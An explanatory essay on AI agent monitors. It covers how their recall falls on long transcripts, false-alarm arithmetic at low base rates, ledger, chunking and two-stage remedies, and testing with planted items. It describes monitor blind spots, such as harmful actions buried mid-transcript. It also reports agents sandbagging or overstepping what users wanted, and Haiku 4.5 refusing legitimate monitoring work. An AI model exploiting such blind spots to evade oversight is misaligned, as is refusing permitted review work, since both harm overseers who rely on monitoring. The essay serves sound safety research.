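An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files and reading the results. A monitor is a model that reads the transcript of those steps and flags harmful actions, such as deleting a database or sending private data to an outside address. Whoever sets up a monitor can usually describe the harm in general terms, which makes monitoring easier in one respect than the hospital manager's task, because the manager doesn't know which complaints to ask about.

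In other respects monitoring is harder, because few transcripts contain any harm, and those that do may contain only a single harmful command. Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026) that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, whereas earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. A 50-token command makes up 0.01% of a 500,000-token transcript. A miss also tends to be worse than a false alarm, because the missed action may permanently destroy data, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time.

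The volume of text pushes companies towards cheap monitors. Reading a million transcripts of 500,000 tokens each would cost $250,000 with Claude Haiku 5.5, at its price for long prompts, and $5 million with GPT-6 Astra, at its base price.

### Nine real alarms among 20,000 false ones

Suppose 10 of a million transcripts (0.001%) contain a harmful action, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 2%. It flags nine of the ten harmful transcripts and about 20,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only one alarm in about 2,200 is real. If a person takes ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes over 3,300 hours, or a month's work for about 20 people.

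If π is the share of transcripts that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then precision is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). When π is tiny, precision depends mostly on f. With recall fixed at 90%, the million transcripts give these results:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.4% | about 4,000 | 1 in 450 |
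| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 1 in 2 |

A loss of recall is almost impossible to detect by counting alarms. If the first monitor's recall fell from 90% to 50%, it would raise four fewer alarms out of about 20,000.

The monitor raises about 2,200 false alarms for each real one, so it is worth running only if missing a harmful action costs more than 2,200 times as much as checking a harmless transcript. Losing a company's main database could easily meet that threshold, but a rude reply wouldn't.

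Some real rates are almost this low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns written by GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. In a million turns, the same monitor would find about 77 of the 86 violations, again among 20,000 false alarms. The estimate comes from automatic labels, which OpenAI warns may be imprecise for rare behaviour. A labeller that wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless turns would produce 10 false flags per 100,000 turns, more than the whole estimate.

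### Flagship monitors on long transcripts

Martin and Roger tested whether transcript length alone reduces a monitor's recall. They used three flagship models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) with a prompt like the one Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. They adjusted the prompt until each model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts.

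In one experiment, the researchers took a harmless transcript of real coding work and added a plainly harmful command, which either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran an unknown script. In the other, they used subtler cases from an existing benchmark, MonitorBench, in which an agent disables a firewall. They lengthened these transcripts by joining them to harmless ones.

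On the firewall cases, the models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when they read the original transcript alone. These multiples depend heavily on the starting miss rate. A monitor that ends up missing 60% of harmful actions would be 30 times worse if it started at 2%, but only twice as bad if it started at 30%. Martin and Roger didn't measure false positive rates exactly, so their results are better for comparing transcript lengths than for ranking the three models. Even the plainly harmful commands became much harder to detect in long transcripts, and no model found all of them.

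Detection was worst when the harmful action was in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall case and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without reasoning detected only 5% of cases. That is little better than flagging just under 2% of transcripts at random, which would give the same false positive rate. Detection fell far less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning.

These models were among the most expensive available, so neither small size nor a low price can explain the misses. The experiment included no cheap monitors, so it provides no direct evidence about them. GPT-5.6 Luna's poor MRCR scores suggest that a cheap model would do even worse, but retrieving the third of eight similar poems is a different task from recognising a dangerous command.

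### Remedies for long transcripts

More reasoning usually raised recall. But Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning allowance when it had one, and more reasoning didn't raise GPT-5.4's recall on the firewall cases that followed a long harmless stretch.

Martin and Roger also inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions after every step the agent took. They had noticed that a model could spot a planted command if the transcript stopped straight after it, which suggested that the model could recognise the harm but lost track of it later. The reminders helped with the obvious commands, but not with the firewall cases when 300,000 harmless tokens came before and after.

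Running the monitor several times as the transcript grows also improved detection, because each harmful action is then near the end of the text in at least one run. If every run starts from the beginning, k evenly spaced runs over N tokens require the monitor to read N(k + 1)/2 tokens in total. For ten runs over 800,000 tokens, that is 4.4 million tokens, 5.5 times as many as in a single reading. False alarms can also accumulate, as they do with repeated readings of the hospital's comments.

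Extra training gave less encouraging results. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 65,000-token transcripts containing invented harmful commands. It became much better at finding similar commands, but its improvement on the firewall cases was not statistically significant. Training it to find unauthorised payments in invented company logs made it slightly better at finding the commands but worse on the firewall cases.

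In all these experiments, the harm occupied a short stretch of text, so they don't measure recall for harm that a monitor can detect only by combining separate steps. Detecting that kind of harm is closer to recognising that 20 scattered complaints describe one problem.

### When harmless transcripts look worse

Longer transcripts can also make a monitor more suspicious of harmless work. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models as monitors, from the small Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.5. The agent being monitored had to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed her friends and pay them. The researchers added harmless email and file searches to the transcripts, making some longer than 50,000 tokens. They paired each harmful transcript with a harmless one that differed only in the violation. In one kind of pair, the user asked the agent to pay the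 "Logistics Lead", whom her files identified as Jake. The agent paid Jake in the harmless transcript and Olivia in the harmful one.

The monitor gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The main measure, the suspicion gap, is the average score for harmful transcripts minus the average for harmless ones. A monitor that gives every transcript the same score has a gap of zero, even if that score is high.

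According to the paper's summary, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones beyond 30,000 tokens. The detailed results for Sonnet 4.5 are a little milder, since the gap between harmful and harmless scores only shrank to almost zero by 50,000 tokens. In both cases the scores were no longer useful, and moving the alarm threshold would only have traded misses for false alarms. This happened at about a tenth of the length of many real transcripts.

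Yang and colleagues propose a two-stage method. A model first reads the whole transcript and copies the relevant facts into a short "ledger", without judging them. For the payment to Olivia, the ledger might record the user's request, the file that names Jake and the payment itself. In a second prompt, the judge scores only the ledger, so it reads a few lines instead of 50,000 tokens. For most types of violation, this raised Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap above 1.5 on the longest transcripts.

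The comparison favours the ledger, however, because the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four types of violation, while the standard monitor had only a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour. Some of the gain may come from telling the model what to look for. A gap of 1.5 points also doesn't give a detection rate. If 5% of harmless transcripts still scored above the alarm threshold, a million of them would produce 50,000 false alarms.

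The results for the two Haiku models are among the few direct results for cheap monitors on longer transcripts. With a ledger, every model, including the small ones, got better at noticing when the agent broke an explicit restriction, such as paying from the wrong budget. But Haiku 3.5 improved little on more complex violations, a limit Yang and colleagues call a "capability floor".

Haiku 4.5 instead refused to score many transcripts when the violation consisted of several payments that exceeded a limit only in total. It refused all transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of longer ones, apparently because it treated the monitoring task as a request to help launder money. A pipeline that counts a refusal as "no alarm" would miss all of these violations. The ledger's neutral wording prevented the refusals, but it sometimes left the judge with a list of payments that no longer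 looked suspicious, so taking notes can lose the important point here, as it can with patients' comments.

### Robustness to length varies by model

Some monitors work well on longer sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, September 2026) tested monitors on a service that might leak one customer's data into another customer's answers. It is often impossible to tell from a single transcript whether this has happened. If an assistant gives a plausible address, for example, the text doesn't show whose it is.

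Xu expresses this limit as balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of harmless answers it approves, so guessing scores 50%. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the transcripts of a leaking system differ from those of a sound one, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). When TV is 0, no monitor of any size can beat 50%.

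To give the monitors a fair chance, Xu ran each request a second time with the other customer's data changed, showed them both runs and told them to block the answer if the stated value differed. Nine models averaged 90.0% on single exchanges. Xu then tested seven models on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Five of them stayed level or improved by up to nine points as the sessions grew longer. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters lost up to 39 points, falling from near-perfect to barely better than chance, and their scores on short sessions did not predict the drop.

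Size doesn't explain which models failed, since the cheap GPT-4o mini was among the five that held up and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was not. The average over all seven models declined smoothly with length, although no individual model did. A company that tested its monitor only on short sessions, or relied on an average for similar models, could easily choose one of the two that failed. But the sessions were synthetic, and the monitors were told exactly which value to compare, so the result may not apply to open-ended monitoring of long coding sessions.

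Instructions mattered more than capability in another of Xu's tests. The leaks were obvious, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, and a 20-line program detected all of them. Nine models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 60.9%. The more capable models did not clearly do better, though with nine models only a large effect would have shown. Telling seven of the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

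Xu also found that monitors with specific instructions miss most leaks outside the part they are told to check. Monitors told to compare only the requested value detected 99.7% of leaks in that value and wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless traffic, but they detected 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors told to react to any difference detected 90.4% of those other leaks but wrongly flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic. The hospital manager faces the same choice between asking about known problems and asking for anything unusual.

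### Cheap monitors on short samples

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest comparison of cheap monitors. It contains 3,010 samples, half harmful and half harmless, paired by task. Some harmful responses break safety rules, for instance by including insecure code. Others abandon a correct answer because the prompt suggests a wrong one (sycophancy), or exploit a loophole in how the work will be assessed (specification gaming). Most samples run from tens of tokens to a few thousand, so the benchmark tests judgement more than the ability to handle long inputs.

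The researchers tested 22 models, mostly ones costing less than $10 per million output tokens. The table ranks some of them, with 1 as the best:

| Model | Rank for fewest misses | Rank for fewest false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5 nano | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 3 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8 | 22 |
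| Qwen3, 14 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 22 | 8 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 20 | 12 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 18 | 16 |

In each family with an ordinary larger and smaller version, the smaller one missed more. For GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen3, the smaller model also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the difference may come from a higher threshold for flagging. The smaller model was worse on both counts only in the Llama family. Across all 22 models, those with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (correlation of −0.54). The large gpt-oss model, which had the fewest false alarms, missed more than most of the cheap models.

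Both models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 missed more than most others. It's unclear whether distillation is the reason, because the benchmark doesn't include the same Qwen models without distillation, and the distilled models are also small and fairly old.

Changing the wording of the prompt moved the error rates about as much as changing the model. Requiring a quotation as evidence for each flag cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's misses from 15% to 7% but raised its false alarms from 36% to 58%. GPT-4o mini's misses fell from 36% to 25%, while its false alarms rose from 32% to 50%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved on both measures, with misses falling from 30% to 20% and false alarms from 39% to 36%. These rates don't match the overall ranking perfectly, so small differences in rank mean little.

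These false alarm rates would make a monitor unusable at the base rates above. A rate of 36% means 360,000 false alarms per million harmless transcripts. Ordinary traffic should produce far fewer, because the benchmark's harmless samples are responses to the same loaded requests as the harmful ones.

Training a small monitor on known examples of a harm mainly helped it catch that same kind of harm. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at first missed 59% of insecure code. After training on such code, it missed almost none and wrongly flagged only 3% of sound code, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code, up from 49%. An eight-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. A company that tested its monitor only on the harms it had trained for would see an excellent score and overlook the decline on other harms.

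The claim that cheap monitors miss more harm in long transcripts is therefore still an inference. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tests cheap models on short text, while Martin and Roger test flagships on long text. *Paranoid Monitors* and Xu tested some small models on longer sessions, where Haiku did poorly and GPT-4o mini did well, but none of those sessions came near 500,000 tokens. A direct test would run a current cheap model and a flagship on the same long transcripts at the same false positive rate.

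### Monitors in use

OpenAI combines a fast monitor with a slower one to detect dangerous requests and answers about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in GPT-5.6 conversations. A classifier first decides whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, classifies the content by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. Unlike the less capable Luna model, Sol and Terra also have classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it writes. If these detect a possible problem, the system pauses the answer while a separate check confirms or dismisses the problem.

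On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system detected 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures, so we can't calculate how many of the alarms would be real.

The system's misses on prompts and answers seem to overlap. For cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on answers. If the overall figure counts a case as detected when either check flags it, independent misses would have given a combined recall of about 95% (1 − 0.251 × 0.202). The actual figure was 80.6%, barely higher than for answers alone, so when the system missed a case in the prompt, it usually missed it in the answer too.

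Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both false alarms and misses for a monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions one at a time. The monitor runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model, with a fast stage followed by a reasoning stage. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send out private data.

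These rates are per action, and a long session contains many actions. If the monitor checks 200 harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 55%. Anthropic can tolerate this because a false alarm usually just makes the agent try another approach, without involving a person.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. Reading more carefully wouldn't necessarily fix that. Anthropic also shortens the transcript by removing the agent's own messages and command results, and found that restoring them made detection worse. But in tests that OpenAI summarises, the UK AI Security Institute found that monitors were much more reliable when they could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning as well as its actions. Shortening a transcript therefore helps only if it keeps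 the evidence the monitor needs.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the share of actions the monitor blocked stayed flat as sessions got longer. This is mildly reassuring, and it fits Martin and Roger's finding that monitors do better when the harmful action is recent, since auto mode always judges the latest action. But a steady block rate doesn't show that recall is steady, because when almost all actions are harmless, the monitor could start missing many more of the harmful ones without visibly changing the share it blocks.

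## Can chunking, checking and a second model make up for size?

Small models tend to do worst on long inputs, so the simplest remedy is to have them read the text in short chunks. This shortens each input, unlike the reminders that Martin and Roger inserted into transcripts.

A small test in 2026 compared chunked and whole-transcript reading on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. GPT-4.1 mini looked for sandbagging, where an agent deliberately underperforms, in 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens. It scored each transcript once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, with the highest chunk score used as the result. Among the cases that whole-transcript reading missed, chunked reading caught about 93% of those in which an agent solved only part of its task, 86% of those in which an agent imitated a weaker model, and 45% of refusals.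 Chunked reading produced no false positives. But both methods missed all 53 transcripts in one category and all 17 in another, so length wasn't the only problem.

False alarms also accumulate over chunks, as they do over the actions in a long session. If each transcript has 50 chunks and the monitor's errors are independent, it can flag only about one harmless chunk in 2,500 to keep false alarms to 2% of harmless transcripts.

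### What splitting a text loses

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the result of chunked reading as a product of three ratios: ρ = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model). The first is the share of the ideal score that is still possible once the text is split into chunks. The second is the share that remains after imperfect merging, and the third is the share that remains after the model's errors within chunks. Shorter chunks improve the third ratio but can worsen the first, because evidence that belongs together ends up in different chunks.

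In one study, five models read texts of 128,000 tokens, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Chunking helped with answering questions, summarising and finding the k-th smallest number in a list. On these tasks, weaker models reading in chunks often beat GPT-4o reading the whole text at once. Chunking failed when the model had to infer a character's identity from a long dialogue, because the clues were spread throughout it. GPT-4o is an old model, and the performance of newer flagship models drops less as texts get longer, so chunking now does less to help a small model catch up.

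The instructions for each chunk can prevent some of the loss. To find the second-smallest number in a list split into chunks, a model must return the two smallest numbers from every chunk, since the two smallest overall may be in the same chunk. Similarly, the hospital can ask for every complaint in a chunk, including those that appear only once, and wait until the merging step to judge which complaints recur.

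### Training a small model to divide the work

In October 2026, Sandlund trained the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to do the splitting itself. The model can see the document only through a tool that reads a range of tokens. A second tool starts a fresh copy of the model with any instruction, and each copy can hold only 8,000 tokens. To count something, a copy typically gives each half of its range to a new copy, and so on until the pieces are small enough to read. Each copy then returns its count to the one that started it, which adds the counts.

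Untrained models used these tools badly. Some gave their copies the original question unchanged, and Claude Opus 4.6 spent $300 on 100 questions and still overcounted. Sandlund therefore trained Qwen on worked examples generated with larger Claude models, so the method is loosely a form of distillation. Its scores on OOLONG, the counting benchmark, were:

| Document length in tokens | GPT-5.4, whole document | Qwen, whole document | Trained Qwen, 8K pieces |
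|---|---|---|---|
| 10K | 71.8% | 53.6% | 60.6% |
| 40K | 60.0% | 38.8% | 53.5% |
| 80K | 53.9% | not tested | 56.1% |
| 160K | 55.6% | not tested | 46.4% |
| 320K | 47.9% | not tested | 47.0% |

The trained model roughly matched GPT-5.4 on the longer documents. It scored slightly higher at 80,000 tokens and nine points lower at 160,000, but with 30 questions at each length, neither difference means much. The training and the splitting were tested together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the gain over ordinary Qwen.

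On RULER, the trained model found every hidden item at every length, but its score for naming the most common words in a list fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Sandlund attributes the drop to lossy merging. In the training examples for this kind of task, each copy passed on only a shortened tally, so a word that just missed the cutoff in many chunks lost most of its count. A complaint that appears once per chunk would disappear in the same way, even if the model read every chunk perfectly.

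### Balancing the sample and sharpening the groups

Another way to shorten the input is to choose which documents the model reads. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, label each opinion by sentiment, emotion and topic, then select a sample in which every label has about the same share as in the full collection. They tested this stratified sampling on product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts, with GPT-5 writing the summaries. Stratified samples of 20 opinions had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.68 for coverage of the collection's topics, compared with 0.57 for random samples. The stratified samples used about 97.5% fewer tokens than the full collections.

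Keeping the original proportions doesn't help rare content. Two of the three selection methods give each label a quota equal to the sample size times its share, rounded to a whole number. For a label with a 0.2% share and a sample of 20, that is 0.04, which rounds to zero. The method then rejects every opinion with that main label, whereas a random sample would have a 4% chance of including one. The sample would need more than 250 opinions to include the hospital's complaint.

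A sample can capture more rare content if it draws more heavily from the comments likely to contain it. Suppose 1,500 comments mention letters or test results, and 16 of the 20 complaints are among them. A random sample of 1,000 comments would contain two complaints on average. Taking 700 from that group and 300 from the other 8,500 comments would raise the average to about 7.6. The hospital would need to know which group to favour, and it would have to weight the counts to estimate how common the complaint is. Since Haiku 5.5 can read the whole collection for about ten cents of input, sampling makes more sense for choosing which comments people read.

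*PRISM* (Douglas, Balci and Aylett-Bullock, 2026) addresses a later loss, when software splits one complaint between two groups or includes it in a larger one where it is hard to find. The method starts with a small encoder, a model that turns texts into numbers representing their meaning. GPT-5 labels about 1,000 pairs of texts by whether they mean essentially the same thing, which costs about $0.20. Training the encoder on these labels makes the numbers more alike for texts with the same meaning. The software then groups texts that are similar enough and leaves the others on their own.

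The groups became purer, meaning they mixed fewer texts with different human labels. With labels from GPT-5 and similarity scores from a large encoder, average purity across cutoffs rose from 0.758 to 0.807 for tweets about disasters and from 0.900 to 0.966 for film reviews, but barely changed for political statements. The small encoder also did better than the large one on the tweets and film reviews. Distillation therefore made the small model better at fine distinctions.

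But Douglas and colleagues didn't measure recall of rare topics, and purity is a poor substitute. A single complaint in its own cluster is perfectly pure, yet a minimum cluster size would remove it. The training pairs may also miss the rare complaint. If 1,000 pairs are drawn at random from the hospital's comments, the chance that at least one pairs two complaints about old addresses is about 0.4%. PRISM's better sampling method favours pairs that the encoder already scores as similar, which should raise that chance by an unknown amount.

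### A cheap model flags and a stronger one decides

In two-stage review, a small model reads everything and a stronger model reads only what the small one flags. If the small model flags 90% of true cases and the stronger one confirms 95% of those, final recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. Of the hospital's 20 complaints, 18 would reach the second stage and about 17 would appear in the report. Even a perfect second model could report only 18 because, like DiFBench's verification prompt, it can remove false findings but can't recover missed ones.

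The 86% figure holds if the two models' errors are independent. If the stronger model would have missed only complaints that the cheap one had already dropped, recall would be 90%. If the two never missed the same complaint, it would be 85%. Missing the same complaints therefore does little harm to recall in this design.

Adding a second model improves precision and costs less than having the stronger model read everything. If the cheap model wrongly flags 5% of the 9,980 other comments, it passes on about 500 false alarms. If the second model wrongly confirms 5% of those, 25 remain, so staff would find 17 real complaints among 42 comments. The stronger model would have read about 520 comments instead of 10,000. The saving is trivial for the hospital, because GPT-6 Astra could read the whole collection for about $8 of input, but it matters much more for a company that monitors millions of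 transcripts.

Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, measured such a system in real use. The system searches a police department's written rules for sections that conflict, repeat each other or are otherwise related. A small Claude Haiku model first reduces one document to a list of single requirements. Haiku then compares each section of another document with that list, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges every pair that Haiku flags. On 127 known related pairs, recall was 0.945 × 0.742 × 0.674 = 0.472.

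About seven pairs were lost before the comparison began, for instance because Haiku hadn't recognised a statement about working hours as a requirement. Haiku then missed about 31, and Sonnet mislabelled or rejected about 29 of the remaining 89. Sonnet kept most of those 29 under the wrong label, so a reviewer would still have seen them, but the pairs Haiku missed could not be recovered.

The length of the requirements list probably explains much of Haiku's loss. When Baker and colleagues gave Haiku a list of only 16 requirements that included the right one, the system's recall was 79.5%. In real use, the list averaged 614. Recall of conflicts in the easier test fell from 88.5% to 42.3% when the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Sonnet as the second model, but the researchers had tuned the prompt for Sonnet.

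Lowering the first stage's threshold keeps more true cases but also forwards more text. In *WebOverlay* (2026), a paper on detecting pop-ups in images of web pages, forwarding 47% of pages kept 69% of the real pop-ups, and keeping 95% required forwarding 89% of pages. The paper recommends running the better model on everything when a miss would have serious consequences. A better first stage can make the trade-off worthwhile. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on detecting misuse, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues first used a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and needs very little compute, then a language model. The combination kept most of the language model's performance and used little more compute than the classifier alone.

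A safer rule is to send the second model whatever the first stage can't settle. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a citation-checking tool marks each citation as real, fake or uncertain, and a language model investigates the uncertain ones. The system counted a citation as fake if neither stage could settle it, and detected 99.0% of fakes with about 4% false alarms. This works only if the first stage flags the cases it is likely to get wrong, and GPT-5.6 Luna was often confident in wrong answers when labelling texts.

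### Repeated readings and shared blind spots

Reading a collection several times and keeping everything that any reading finds raises recall quickly if the readings miss things independently. But suppose the model always misses a share b of the complaints, perhaps because they are too indirect, and finds each of the others with probability s in each reading. Recall after k readings is (1 − b) · (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ), which can't exceed 1 − b.

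The table compares two models that both find 60% of the complaints in one reading. One misses complaints at random, while the other always misses the same 30%.

| Readings | Recall, independent misses | Recall, 30% never seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% |

These models look the same after a single reading, but if a theme needs 15 notes to appear in the report, the difference between them determines whether it can appear. The model with a blind spot can find at most 14 of the 20 complaints, so the theme would never appear, no matter how many times the hospital repeated the reading.

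*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports a gain from repeated runs close to what independent runs would give. GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease, and the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against official guidelines. One run caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. However, GPT-5.4 wrote new answers for each run, so an error missing from one run's results may not have been in that run's answer. A second reading can add much less when the text stays the same. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) tested the removal of private details from medical notes, and recall on a small set of difficult notes was 85.0% with either one reading or two.

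A second model often has the same blind spots as the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes when judging which of two answers is better. It estimates that n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4. Between a flagship and a small open model, the correlation was only 0.07. A small model from a different family may therefore add more to a flagship's reading than another flagship would, although it also makes more errors.

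Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same problem when a second model checked a cheaper one. When Jev, a very cheap classifier, made its most confident errors, language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, against the 50% expected from independent errors. More expensive models repeated these errors too. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

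How the results are combined also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on any given question 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A majority vote is particularly risky for rare complaints. If each of three readings has a 40% chance of finding a complaint, the chance that at least two find it is only 35%. Keeping anything that any reading flags would find it 78% of the time, but would also raise more false alarms.

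People can supply some of the missing variety. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions on research papers, some by people and some by language models. Seven eligible papers were each included by only one set, and in every case it was a human one.

### Planting items to measure the loss

Agreement between models is an unreliable way to estimate how much they miss. Suppose two readings each find 12 complaints, and 10 of those appear in both. The usual estimate of the total is 12 × 12 / 10, or about 14. If both readings have the blind spot in the table, the true total is 20. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that estimates based on agreement usually assume independent errors and fail when models make the same errors.

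One direct test is to plant known items and count how many appear in the output. The hospital could invent three complaints that don't occur in its collection, write 20 versions of each, and add them to the 10,000 comments. Each complaint would make up about 0.2% of the collection, the same share as the real one. Planting 60 versions of a single complaint would make it three times as common and so easier to keep. The versions should differ in wording, and some should mention the problem only in passing, at the end of a comment about something else. Staff should also spread them across the start, middle and end of the chunks.

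The pipeline then runs as usual, and staff check the notes, the merged list and the final report for the planted items to see where each loss happens. If the notes contain 19 of 20 versions but the report omits the complaint, a larger reading model would probably not help. Running a small and a large model on the same planted collection would also show what the larger model adds for its extra cost. The test should use the real length and chunk size, since short tests can mislead, as they did for two of the monitors Xu tested.

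If the notes contain all 60 plants, the miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence, because a model that missed 5% would find all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). If the notes lack three, the estimated miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 plants without a miss. These figures assume that misses are independent, but a model that fails to understand one of the three invented complaints may miss all 20 versions of it.

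The test gives a much weaker bound for whole themes, because it contains only three. If all three reach the report, the true rate of lost themes could still be as high as 63%. To get the 5% bound, the hospital would need 60 different themes, for instance three in each of 20 runs. At Haiku 5.5's prices, the input for 20 readings would cost about $2, so the main expense would be writing the planted text.

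Planted items may be easier to find than real ones. Someone who invents a complaint tends to state it clearly, and its style may differ from that of the surrounding comments. Real patients may leave out the important word, misspell it or assume that the reader knows the background. Staff can reduce this difference by adapting real comments from earlier years and by inserting a sentence into an existing comment instead of adding a new one. Even then, the measured recall is best treated as an upper limit.

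Using a model to write or select test items can also hide omissions. Baker and colleagues used Haiku both to find candidate pairs for their benchmark and to extract requirements in their system. They warn that any kind of rule Haiku regularly overlooks would be missing from both the benchmark and the extracted requirements, so the system would look complete when it wasn't.

Planted complaints also can't reveal the kinds that nobody thought to imitate, so people still need to read some of what the model discarded. In the cardiology study, a doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts, and the study used this review to estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. A random sample of this size is too small for very rare content. Even reading 300 unflagged comments and finding no missed complaint would show only that fewer than 1% contain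 one, which could still mean almost 100 missed complaints in the hospital's collection.

The same hours are better spent reading the items on which models disagree. Of the claims the checker had accepted, 27% of those disputed by a second model were wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. The sample contained only 11 disputed claims, and this method can't find errors that both models share.

### Checking for invented themes

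To catch invented themes, the hospital can require the model to support every theme with exact quotations and their comment numbers. A simple program can then confirm that each quotation appears in the cited comment. Policy Central's reports include quotations, but no program checks them against the source.

A real quotation may still fail to support its theme. In Barali and Paudel's experiment, for example, a model listed an email sign-off as a request. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the comments. If a theme has 20 comments, staff can read them all in a few minutes. If it supposedly has 600, reading a random 50 would show whether the label fits and roughly how far the count is inflated. If only 30 of the 50 fit, the true number is probably closer to 360.

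The hospital can also test whether the model invents problems. When it asks about specific risks, it can include a few that it knows are absent, such as complaints about a ward it doesn't have. The share of these that the model reports finding gives a rough idea of how far to trust its other answers.
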